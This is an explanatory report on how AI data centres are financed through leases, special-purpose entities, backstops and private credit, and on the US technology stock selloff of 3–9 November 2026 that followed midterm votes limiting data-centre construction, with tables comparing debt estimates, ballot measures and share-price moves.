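# The November 2026 selloff in US technology stocks and Andrew Bailey's warning about AI valuations

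## How AI data centres are paid for

US technology shares fell sharply on 5 November 2026, two days after midterm elections in which US voters backed limits on data centres. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, entered a correction, meaning it had fallen at least 10% from its recent peak. On 9 November, Reuters reported that lenders had become reluctant to finance more AI projects (*Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff*, 2026). The same day, Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, said in Zurich that markets might be overvaluing AI.

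The shares, the loans and the speech all concern the construction of AI data centres. An AI data centre is a large building, or a campus of them, that houses specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the power and cooling equipment to run them. Companies book the cost as capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets. *Financing the AI buildout* (Brookings, 2026) estimates that data centres could need investment equal to 3.6% of GDP every year through 2032. Few companies can fund their share from earnings alone, so most builders borrow. The form of the borrowing determines who loses money if demand for AI falls short.

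Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and technology companies building data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that rent out AI computing power and often borrow heavily to build it.

### From the site to the rent

In a typical project, a property developer finds land and a power connection, then sets up a special-purpose entity, a company whose only business is to own that data centre. The entity is sometimes a joint venture with an investment fund or a technology company. Its owners put in some of their own money, the equity, and the entity borrows the rest. If the project fails, the lenders can usually take the building and its income but not the developer's other property.

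Lenders will advance money against an unfinished data centre because a tenant, which may be a hyperscaler, a neocloud or an AI developer, has already signed a long lease on it. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that developers use leases from companies with strong credit to finance construction. The tenant's credit in effect lowers the cost of the developer's loan "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the tenant.

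A $16 billion data-centre project for the software and cloud company Oracle shows how closely debt can be matched to a lease. PIMCO, a large bond investor, anchored the borrowing. According to debtserious in *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*, PIMCO pushed for long-term, higher-yield bonds to match the long lease, instead of shorter, cheaper debt. The match matters to both sides because if a loan falls due in year five of a fifteen-year lease, the owner has to find a new lender at whatever rate then prevails, and the old lender may not be repaid if the owner can't find one.

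Data-centre debt comes from banks, bond investors and, increasingly, private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. Projects often divide their debt into a senior layer, whose holders have first claim on the income, and junior layers, whose holders take losses earlier and charge more interest in return. The Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (US investment companies that lend mostly to smaller firms) and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier layers. It also put the exposure of the largest US bank holding companies at close to $1 trillion, but that figure includes lending to big technology firms and utilities as well as to data-centre developers, so it overstates the banks' exposure to the data centres alone.

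The chips are a separate purchase, often financed with a separate loan. In many projects, the landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own GPUs. A hyperscaler can buy them outright, but a neocloud or young AI developer usually has to borrow against them. Chips are risky collateral because they lose value as better ones reach the market.

A backstop is a stronger company's promise to pay if the borrower or tenant does not. Reuters reported that chipmakers typically backstop the senior debt that buys an AI company's chips, and that they also guarantee the payments on its long data-centre lease. Other large companies make similar promises. By early November, according to the same report, guarantees from Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, no longer satisfied every lender.

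Chipmakers also guarantee a minimum resale value for GPUs used as loan collateral, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Federal Reserve's November report. For example, if the guaranteed value of a batch of GPUs is $40 million and they sell for $25 million when the loan ends, the chipmaker pays the $15 million difference. The guarantee helps the chipmaker sell to customers who could not otherwise borrow enough, but the chipmaker would have to pay just when the market for its chips has weakened.

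Guarantors often hold shares in the companies they support. A chipmaker may invest in a neocloud, which spends the money on that chipmaker's GPUs. The Federal Reserve calls this circular financing and, 樊 reports, judges that the firms involved may be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance-sheet liabilities suggest. The arrangement can make commercial sense for each party, but a sale that the seller partly funds is weaker evidence of demand than one the customer funds itself.

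Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have commitments under leases, guarantees and contracts that exceed their ordinary debt. The Federal Reserve counted over $1 trillion of leases that the seven companies had signed but that had yet to start. It counted another $2 trillion or more of resale-value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for an agreed amount of a service whether or not it uses it. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expected the companies' ordinary debt to exceed $800 billion before the end of the year, Lichtenberg reported.

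The sum of these numbers is not a measure of debt. The $3 trillion is undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts the same as a dollar due next month. A lease also gives the tenant a usable building, and a guarantee costs nothing unless somebody else fails to pay. The Bank of England's total for hyperscalers, just over $4 trillion, includes the same kinds of commitment. *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities alongside debt already issued. The total is best read as an upper limit on what the companies might have to pay.

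### Paying from profits and paying from loans

A hyperscaler has a large, profitable business in advertising, software, retail or cloud computing. It can use that income to build data centres, and the other income continues if AI disappoints. A neocloud has little besides its data centres. It repays old loans by renting out computing power and needs new loans to grow. In October 2026, for example, Nebius took a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup, secured on its assets, to develop data centres, buy GPUs and meet general expenses. Each new loan depends on lenders' confidence at the time, which is partly reflected in the spread, the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond of the same length.

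According to the Federal Reserve, strong cash flow reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until this year. By the autumn of 2026, capital spending exceeded cash flow from operations at several of the largest builders. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) gives figures from company accounts. In the quarter to September, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in cash, and the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, or $1.82 for every dollar that came in. Alphabet reported negative free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of $9.1 billion in its accounts to the end of September. Oracle's operations brought in $23.1 billion, while its capital spending was $28.5 billion.

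Oracle falls between the two groups. Baird Equity Research, a stockbroker's research arm, classes it with the neoclouds as a company that construction delays could hurt, while most counts of AI debt group it with Amazon and Microsoft. Its older software business gives it income that CoreWeave lacks, but it is less able than Alphabet to absorb mistakes.

A shortfall of this kind gives the hyperscalers a reason to care what bond investors think, which they could once largely ignore. It does not mean that Amazon cannot pay its debts, because Amazon could close the gap by building less. In *Building AI on credit*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, the bank for central banks, Eren (2026) also finds that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements finance a rising share of AI capital spending.

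### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a data centre costs $1 billion. Its owners put in $200 million of equity and borrow $800 million at 7%, so they owe $56 million of interest a year. The lease brings in $84 million a year after running costs.

Lenders judge such a project by its coverage ratio, its yearly income divided by the debt payments due that year. Here only interest is due, so coverage is $84 million ÷ $56 million, or 1.5. The owners keep the remaining $28 million, a 14% return on their $200 million. If they had paid the full $1 billion themselves, they would have earned only 8.4%, which is why owners borrow even when they have a choice.

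| Case | Net lease income | Interest due | Coverage | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $84m | $56m | 1.50 | $28m |
| Interest rate of 8% | $84m | $64m | 1.31 | $20m |
| Lease income down by a third | $56m | $56m | 1.00 | nothing |
| Both together | $56m | $64m | 0.88 | a shortfall of $8m |
| Opening delayed by a year | nothing | $56m | 0 | a shortfall of $56m |

A rise of one percentage point (100 basis points) in the interest rate reduces the owners' $28 million by $8 million. Owners with a floating-rate loan pay the higher rate at once, while those with a fixed-rate loan are unaffected until the loan matures and they have to replace it.

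If the tenant cuts its payments by a third, the income just covers the interest and the owners get nothing. With a backstop, the guarantor would pay the missing $28 million a year, keeping the lender's coverage at 1.5. Over ten years, the guarantor would pay $280 million, even if it never used the building.

Delay does more damage than either. If the power connection or a permit arrives a year late, the owners still owe interest but collect no rent. Assuming they have already drawn the full loan, they must find $56 million, which is 28% of their equity and equal to two years of the surplus they had planned on. A local moratorium on construction is therefore a credit risk for lenders, and the election result of 3 November was directly relevant to calculations like this one.

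The example makes the project look safer by leaving out repayment of the loan principal. If the owners repaid the $800 million in equal yearly payments over 20 years at 7%, they would owe about $75.5 million a year and coverage would start at 1.11. An owner who pays only interest has higher coverage each year but has to refinance the entire $800 million at the end of the loan, when the chips are old and the lease may be close to expiry.

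### How much the industry borrowed in 2026

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 range from about $250 billion to more than $680 billion. Most of the gap comes from differing definitions of an AI borrower.

Goldman Sachs Research estimated that hyperscalers worldwide would issue $250 billion of debt in fiscal 2026 and $420 billion in 2027. The Bank of England's count of global AI-related debt issuance was much higher, at about $450 billion by early September, more than double the total for all of 2025, as Dina reported in *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026).

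The Bank's total is higher because it covers more types of borrower. Goldman's $250 billion includes only the hyperscalers' borrowing, while "AI-related debt" can also include borrowing by neoclouds, data-centre operators, chipmakers and the special-purpose entities that own single sites. The difference in periods cannot explain the higher total, since the Bank's number covers only about eight months of 2026 and Goldman's covers full fiscal years (Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May).

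Goldman's wider count of AI debt issuance had reached $489 billion by July, with the hyperscalers responsible for about 40%, according to 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026), a brief second-hand summary on a Chinese financial site. The hyperscalers' share is roughly $196 billion, which is plausible for seven months if their full-year total is $250 billion. Other borrowers accounted for the remaining $293 billion or so. Goldman's July count was also higher than the Bank of England's in September, so even the broad measures cover different borrowing.

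Later figures follow the same pattern. In late November the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds for the year. Borrowing by chipmakers and data-centre operators came on top of that, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives estimates of $228 billion to $296 billion for bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and $570 billion to $680 billion when riskier, high-yield borrowers are included. The $680 billion figure corresponds to the Federal Reserve's count of debt tied to "advanced computing".

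| Amount | What it covers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250bn | Hyperscaler debt | Fiscal 2026, estimate | Goldman Sachs Research, in Reuters |
| Over $305bn | Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds | 2026, estimate | Bank of England, in Dow Jones |
| About $450bn | AI-related debt worldwide | To early September | Bank of England, in Dina |
| $489bn | AI-related debt, wider count | To July | Goldman Sachs, in 中财网 |
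| Over $680bn | Advanced-computing debt | To October | Federal Reserve, in EconoTimes |

Private credit is the hardest part to measure. The Federal Reserve's $680 billion figure includes public deals and Rule 144A securities, which issuers sell to large institutions without a full public registration. It excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, which a borrower negotiates directly with a small number of investors. The Federal Reserve's estimate of the outstanding stock, more than $1.1 trillion, covers only public debt, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that sizeable private deals make the full amount harder to establish. The closest figure to a total is Goldman's, also reported by 中财网, of almost $200 billion in private-market data-centre deals since the start of 2025. Adding that to a count of public debt could count some deals twice.

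AI borrowing has grown by every measure. The Federal Reserve's figure for all of 2023 was $130 billion, less than a fifth of the total for roughly the first ten months of 2026. Over the same years, advanced computing's share of the bonds sold by US non-financial companies with good credit ratings rose from under 6% to about 31%. An investor who buys a broad fund of safe corporate bonds now lends a good deal of money to AI builders, perhaps without having decided to. The borrowing continued up to the day of the market fall. By Moltzen's count, four companies raised $50 billion and a further €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November.

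### Why nobody can yet say whether it will pay

Most of the spending on a data centre comes years before most of the income. The developer has to buy land, secure power and build, and someone has to order the chips, all based on a forecast of what customers will pay for computing once the centre opens. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of it financed externally, mostly through debt. Borrowers will owe interest on that debt even if income falls short of the forecast.

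A long lease protects the landlord from this uncertainty by passing it to the tenant. The landlord profits if the tenant pays. A neocloud tenant profits only if it can rent out its GPUs for more than the cost of the lease and the chip loan, and its customers are often AI developers that are themselves spending more than they earn. All of these companies depend on the businesses and individuals who pay to use AI. If those users pay less than expected, developers that can't absorb the loss may fail to pay the neocloud, which may then fail to pay its landlord and lenders.

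Company accounts do not show how much AI data centres will earn. Amazon's $42.4 billion of operating cash flow came from all its businesses, from online shopping to cloud services, so the figure does not show how much came from AI. The $77.3 billion of capex is cash already spent.

Some of the revenue that chipmakers and cloud companies report began as their own investment in a customer. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) argues that this circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge, and that current share valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", but also credits AI investment with supporting global growth. It links recent swings in asset prices to doubts about how fast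 the industry can build data centres and how much of the investment will turn into earnings.

The Federal Reserve compared AI investment with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and said its pace may soon exceed that of the boom. Telecommunications companies had borrowed to lay networks well before there was enough traffic to fill them. Much of that capacity was eventually used, but too late for many of the companies that had paid for it. The main reason to expect a better outcome for lenders this time was the hyperscalers' cash flow, which no longer covers the cost of construction at Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle.

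## The fall in US technology stocks, 3–9 November 2026

Shares in AI companies had been falling for four weeks before the US midterm elections on 3 November. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly every company listed on the Nasdaq exchange, closed at a record on 6 October but ended the month 5.2% lower than it began, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech sell-off offsets industrial gains* (2026). ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) called the index's 2.6% fall on 22 October "the latest shudder for AI stocks".

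Almazora reported in *Markets plunge* (2026) that the narrower Nasdaq 100 was in a correction by Monday 2 November, the day before the vote. The election result therefore cannot have started that correction. The Nasdaq Composite entered a correction on 5 November.

### The elections and ballot measures of 3 November

Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they also took ten state legislative chambers from the Republicans, including the Texas House and both chambers in Arizona and Wisconsin. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium on data centres, but Congress could not impose one without President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. States and towns can act sooner, through permits, zoning and tax breaks.

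Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and favoured limits in 40 of them.

| Measure | Result | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Approved | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban | Approved | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | Approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules for unzoned land | Approved | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
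| Public vote on certain large projects | Approved | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | Approved | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | Approved | 2 | Illinois |
| Non-binding statement of support | Rejected | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning of land to allow data centres | Rejected | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio |
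| Data centres as an approved land use | Rejected | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Terms for talks with the developer EdgeConneX | Rejected | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |
| Review requirement for certain developments | Rejected | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

Only Harwood's voters rejected a restriction. Some of the partial bans have only narrow exceptions, while others cover only large data centres. In Grove City, developers now need voters' approval for any project that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or use over 500,000 gallons of water daily. The Janesville measure applies to one proposed site, and only if the project costs more than $450 million.

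*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development and that citizens had initiated more than half of the measures. Mahoney overstates the result by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and several others only add a step to the approval process.

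Ohio held 21 of the 41 local votes. Texas and Georgia, two states that worried investors that week, held none. Investors who feared for projects in Texas were therefore responding to the change in who governs the state rather than to a local vote on a ban. The local votes were also less surprising than headlines made them seem, because voters had favoured limits in all six data-centre measures decided earlier in the year.

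US markets closed on 3 November before the results came in. Chip shares rose that day, with AMD up 3.65%, Broadcom up 3.07%, and Micron and Nvidia each up more than 2%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound* (2026).

### The rally of 4 November

Share prices at first rose on the result. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, gained 3.0%, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. The S&P 500, which covers about 500 large companies, gained 1.6% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.4%. Much of the rally had little to do with AI. Brent crude oil fell more than 8%, to $94.62 a barrel. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge following midterm elections, oil plunge* (2026) explains that oil fell because traders thought the result would increase pressure to settle the conflicts in the Middle East. *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted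 just one day* (Gioino, 2026) adds that investors seemed to hope a divided government would mean steadier policy.

Some AI-related shares rose and others fell. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple each rose more than 5%, and Microsoft and Apple reached record highs. Vistra, a power producer, fell 14%, Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell 13%, and Nvidia fell 3%. CoreWeave fell roughly 10%, judging by the two-day decline in Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026).

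That division makes sense if investors expected the vote to slow construction, because a hyperscaler that builds less keeps more cash and its suppliers lose sales. According to Gioino, some analysts argued that political resistance could partly deflate an AI bubble (prices well above what later returns can justify) without bursting it.

The selling then spread to Asia. South Korea's Kospi index closed down 5.28% after trading halts during the session, Taiwan's main index lost 3.2% and Japan's Nikkei lost 1.79%.

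### The fall of 5 November

On Thursday 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, the Nasdaq Composite 5.5% and the Dow 3.4%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) reported that all 11 S&P 500 sectors closed lower, although according to Gioino four of them had been up earlier in the day. The VIX, a measure of the price swings investors expect in the S&P 500, rose about 70% to 28.18, its highest close since late March.

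The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 12%. Both figures come from *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report written after the close and published in The Straits Times.

Published figures for individual companies differ mainly because several reporters wrote while the market was still open. The company figures in Fortune's articles by Oreskovic and Gioino are all intraday.

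| Share or index | Part in the AI buildout | During 5 November | At the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | −14% | −17.3% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −14% | more than −17% |
| Nebius | Neocloud | −13% to −17% | −15% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 30 chip companies | −9.75% | −12% |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | −9% | −9.8% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −8% | −9.3% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | fell sharply | −7.4% |
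| S&P 500 | Broad market | −3.8% | −4.4% |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | −2.8% | −3.6% |
| Meta | Hyperscaler | −3.4% | −2% to −4% |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | −1% | −2.2% |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | −1.7% | −2.2% |

The intraday figures come from Oreskovic, Gioino and Almazora. Most closing figures come from The Straits Times and from Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), which gives only a range for Meta. The Micron figure comes from Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026).

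The reported losses depend on when a report was written. CoreWeave's shares were down 14.9% in late morning, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026), but recovered about a third of that loss by the close. AMD's shares were also down about 15% in the morning and kept falling.

Some stocks fell for company-specific reasons. Qualcomm was down more than 11% during the day after its smartphone chip sales missed forecasts. Tesla was down 9% and SpaceX 11.4%. Elon Musk, who leads both, had spent nearly half a billion dollars backing Republican candidates. But AppLovin, an advertising technology company, rose 31% on strong results.

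### The size of the loss

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, so when it falls, shareholders lose money on paper but the company loses no cash. Widely circulated figures for the loss on 5 November included $2.5 trillion, $3 trillion and £2.4 trillion.

Reuters reported that the Nasdaq 100 had lost $2.5 trillion in value at the close, while Stanciuc put the loss at $2.3 trillion for the same 6.4% fall. The Reuters figure fits better with Almazora's, which was more than $2 trillion when the index was down about 5.2%, because a 6.4% fall would be proportionally worth about $2.5 trillion.

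Oreskovic's article gives a midday loss of more than $3 trillion for the Nasdaq. Gioino gives roughly $3 trillion for all US stocks, which is more plausible. If a 5.2% fall had cost Nasdaq companies $3 trillion, they would have been worth about $58 trillion beforehand. The Reuters numbers imply a value of only about $39 trillion for the Nasdaq 100, which contains most of the exchange's largest companies.

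The £2.4 trillion figure, from Alencar's *Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations* (2026), also covers the whole US stock market. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, for example, it equals about $3.1 trillion. The Nasdaq 100's $2.5 trillion loss is part of that wider loss, so adding the two figures would count the same losses twice.

Reports also mixed up the historical comparisons for different indexes. Fortune's headline described the selloff as the biggest in technology since Covid, but in Oreskovic's text the comparison with March 2020 applies to the chip index. That index was on course for its largest one-day loss since then and fell further before the close. The drops in the Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500 were the largest since April 2025, when Trump announced the "Liberation Day" tariffs.

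### Trading on 6 and 9 November

On Friday, the Composite regained 264 of the 1,422 points it had lost on Thursday, and the Dow fell again. Micron rose 5.1%, Nvidia 2.8% and CoreWeave 6.3%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points as Tech Stocks Rebound*. Microsoft fell 1.0% amid reports that it planned to use fewer neoclouds. South Korea's exchange had again halted trading that morning, as Sunny K S reported in *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100* (2026).

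| Close on | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | 7,541 (−0.5%) | 25,164 (−1.1%) | 51,984 (+0.4%) |
| 3 November | 7,569 (+0.4%) | 25,372 (+0.8%) | 51,787 (−0.4%) |
| 4 November | 7,689 (+1.6%) | 25,737 (+1.4%) | 53,356 (+3.0%) |
| 5 November | 7,354 (−4.4%) | 24,315 (−5.5%) | 51,523 (−3.4%) |
| 6 November | 7,376 (+0.3%) | 24,579 (+1.1%) | 51,285 (−0.5%) |

Part of Thursday's fall reversed Wednesday's rally. From the close on election day to the close on 5 November, the S&P 500 lost 2.8%, the Composite 4.2% and the Dow 0.5%.

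On Monday 9 November, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq composite indices were each up by more than 2% when Alencar's article appeared in the early afternoon, New York time. Nvidia was down 5% after news about the company. A 2% gain would have put the Nasdaq Composite at about 25,070, still below its election-day level. The index closed only slightly higher, at 25,136, on 13 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026).

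### The explanations given at the time

Most analysts first discussed limits on construction. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, cited the governorships that Democrats had won and expected a slower buildout to be the lasting theme. Melissa Brown of SimCorp, an investment software company, thought politicians were unlikely to stop construction altogether, but said a slowdown would still matter because the case for AI growth had depended on building quickly. Trump also blamed the Democrats and called the fall a "sad thing to watch".

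UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the data-centre capacity the US was expected to add in 2028. Dan Ives, a usually bullish technology analyst at Yorkville Ives, expected that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the US would not be built. He thought up to 20% could face a much longer regulatory process.

Ives's two shares add up to UBS's 30%, but the match means little because Ives counted sites of all sizes over several years, while UBS measured capacity in a single year. Both made their estimates within days of the vote, before the newly elected governors had taken office or issued any rules. Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management expected most of the difficulty to fall on the many data centres that still need permits, rather than on those already approved.

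Ives also now expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of in 2028 or 2029, though spending would still exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Slower growth in spending can hurt a supplier's shares badly even if its sales never fall. If investors expect a chipmaker's sales to grow by 40% a year for three years, and then change their forecast to 40%, 20% and 10%, they still expect sales to rise every year, but sales in the third year would be a third lower than they had first expected.

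Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, gave some support to the view that construction would slow. At a conference on 4 November, between the vote and the fall, she acknowledged that building data centres in the US was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was now considering whether to build abroad. She was describing a hedge for very large investments and announced no project. Building abroad instead would take business from US landowners, power companies and neoclouds with American sites, but it might not reduce chipmakers' sales.

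Others thought AI shares had been vulnerable before the election because investors doubted that the spending would earn enough. Ted Parkhill, the head of Incline Investment Management, described a market moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI". He had no doubt that AI would be transformative, but thought some AI shares cost too much. Several portfolio managers were not surprised that chip shares fell, because the shares had risen so far.

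The last explanation was debt. The Straits Times reported fears of a reckoning for smaller companies, which were already finding it harder to raise money because of higher interest rates. The price of credit default swaps on CoreWeave, which pay out if the company defaults, reached a record on 5 November. A five-year swap cost 1,267.9 basis points a year, or about $1.27 million a year to insure $10 million of debt. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implies roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. Investors probably thought default was less likely than that, because sellers of swaps also charge for bearing the risk. Swaps on the chipmaker Intel also reached a record, but of only 149.7 basis points.

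Debt and construction limits are hard to treat as rival explanations, because construction delays make debt harder to repay. Sunny K S considered both, asking who can slow construction, who pays for delays and how long funders can wait.

### Which shares fell most

Shares fell most at companies that sell to data-centre builders or depend on rapid construction themselves. Chipmakers and neoclouds lost about 9% to 17% on Thursday 5 November, while the hyperscalers in the table all lost less than the S&P 500. Microsoft and Amazon closed above their election-day prices because they had gained more on Wednesday than they lost on Thursday.

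A sudden loss of faith in AI profits would probably have produced a different result, because hyperscalers are paying for much of the construction and should suffer if AI services earn too little. But their other businesses partly protect them, and investors may have thought that political limits would keep them from overspending. Investors could therefore have doubted AI profits without causing a large fall in Amazon's shares.

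Debt cannot be the whole explanation either. AMD does not borrow heavily to build data centres, yet it fell much further on the day than CoreWeave, which does. But some of AMD's and Nvidia's customers buy chips with borrowed money. Those customers would order fewer chips if lenders withdrew, but also if a town refused a permit or a hyperscaler decided to spend less. Each of these would push down the same shares, so one day's prices are not enough to tell their effects apart.

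The chip index fell 12% in one day, which suggests that investors feared more than Ives's low estimate. Chipmakers also sell to data centres abroad and to those already operating, so losing 10% of planned US sites would reduce their expected data-centre sales by less than 10%. Investors may have expected much wider restrictions, or the vote may have given them a reason to act on doubts they already had. Weak results had also hurt Qualcomm and the chip designer Arm, and the falls in all 11 sectors indicate that some of the selling was market-wide.

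The same day, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-centre projects from the neoclouds Nebius, IREN and Nscale, which would have worried their investors whatever the election result. Rising interest rates are a less convincing cause of Thursday's fall. Two Federal Reserve officials hinted at further increases, but Stanciuc reported that the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84% because some investors were looking for safety.

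The timing is better evidence that the election triggered the fall. Vistra, Vertiv and CoreWeave fell on 4 November, as soon as investors could trade on the result, even though the wider market was rising. The chip shares that had gained on election day also fell.

The election result explains much less of the decline since early October. The Composite fell by roughly 3,300 points between its record and the close on 5 November, and about two-thirds of that fall came before vote counting began. CoreWeave and Nebius lost half or more of their value over the same period. CoreWeave must have lost nearly 40% by election day, given its falls on 4 and 5 November. Some investors may have sold in October because they expected a Democratic victory, but The Straits Times traces the concern about neocloud financing to the rise in US interest rates in late summer.

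## Lenders become more selective, September–November 2026

AI builders were having trouble raising money by September, before the election and the 6 October peak in technology shares. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, cites Financial Times figures that put AI-related debt issuance worldwide at $23 billion in September, down from $113 billion in June. One quiet month could reflect borrowers choosing to wait rather than lenders turning them away, and the largest companies borrowed heavily again at the end of October. But several companies also gave up plans to sell shares, and the prices of existing data-centre bonds fell.

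### Abandoned share sales

Lenders benefit when a company raises money through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, because shareholders' money absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. A company that cannot sell shares therefore has less protection to offer its next lender.

SB Energy, an energy developer backed by the Japanese group SoftBank, was the first to stop. It suspended meetings with prospective investors on 22 September, according to 杨's Chinese-language analysis, *黑石AirTrunk推迟15亿美元REIT IPO*. The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026) lists the pause among the setbacks of the week before its mid-October publication. If 杨's date is right, SB Energy stopped two weeks before the Nasdaq Composite's record, so the October fall in technology shares cannot have been the reason.

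Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator backed by Nvidia, shelved a $5 billion IPO on 9 October. It blamed volatile markets and said it would raise money privately, but Murdoch and Chen (2026) reported in *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* that demand had been lukewarm. Price was a large part of the problem, because Firmus wanted a valuation of about $30 billion, nearly three times the $10.5 billion at which private investors had bought in during August. A fund manager at Ten Cap, an Australian investment firm, thought Firmus was worth less than a quarter of the asking valuation. A multibillion-dollar agreement with another data-centre company had also collapsed a week before the planned listing. Investors could have rejected Firmus for these reasons while remaining keen on AI.

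AirTrunk's postponed listing is harder to dismiss, because the Blackstone-backed company runs finished data centres across Asia and Australia, with hyperscalers as tenants. It planned to put some of the data centres into a real estate investment trust (REIT), a company that owns buildings and passes most of the rent to its shareholders, and raise about $1.5 billion by listing the trust in Singapore. Two people with direct knowledge of the decision blamed market conditions for the postponement, according to AsiaOne's *AirTrunk to delay Singapore IPO, WSJ reports* (2026).

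杨 attributes the delay mainly to interest rates. AirTrunk had considered raising the trust's yearly payout from 5.5% of the share price to about 6%. With the same rental income, that would mean selling the shares for about 8% less. But ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.22% on 13 October, so even the higher payout offered investors only 0.78 percentage points more for the extra risk. Investors could reasonably turn that down even if they trusted Microsoft and Google to pay the rent. Vitro, the data-centre arm of the Philippine telecoms company PLDT, also blamed higher rates when it postponed its own trust listing to 2027.

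### Bond prices in October

By 16 October, bonds for several prominent data-centre projects had fallen below par, meaning that buyers were paying less than their full face value of 100 cents on the dollar. The prices below are from the Financial Times, as cited in 董's *澳大利亚数据中心IPO连环折戟*.

| Bond | Companies involved | Cents on the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl | About 92 |
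| Project Excalibur, Georgia | QTS, with Microsoft as tenant | Below 88 |
| Louisiana project | Hut 8 | About 94 |
| Texas project | Hut 8 | About 92 |
| Michigan AI campus | Oracle | 87 |
| Company bonds | CoreWeave | Below 80 |

Long bonds lose value when buyers demand a higher yield, either because government bonds pay more or because the borrower looks riskier. For example, a 20-year bond that pays 6% a year falls to about 89 cents on the dollar if buyers start to demand 7%. A price of 88 or 92 therefore does not mean that investors expected Microsoft or Meta to stop paying rent. US interest rates had been rising since late summer, so part of the fall in these bonds had nothing to do with AI.

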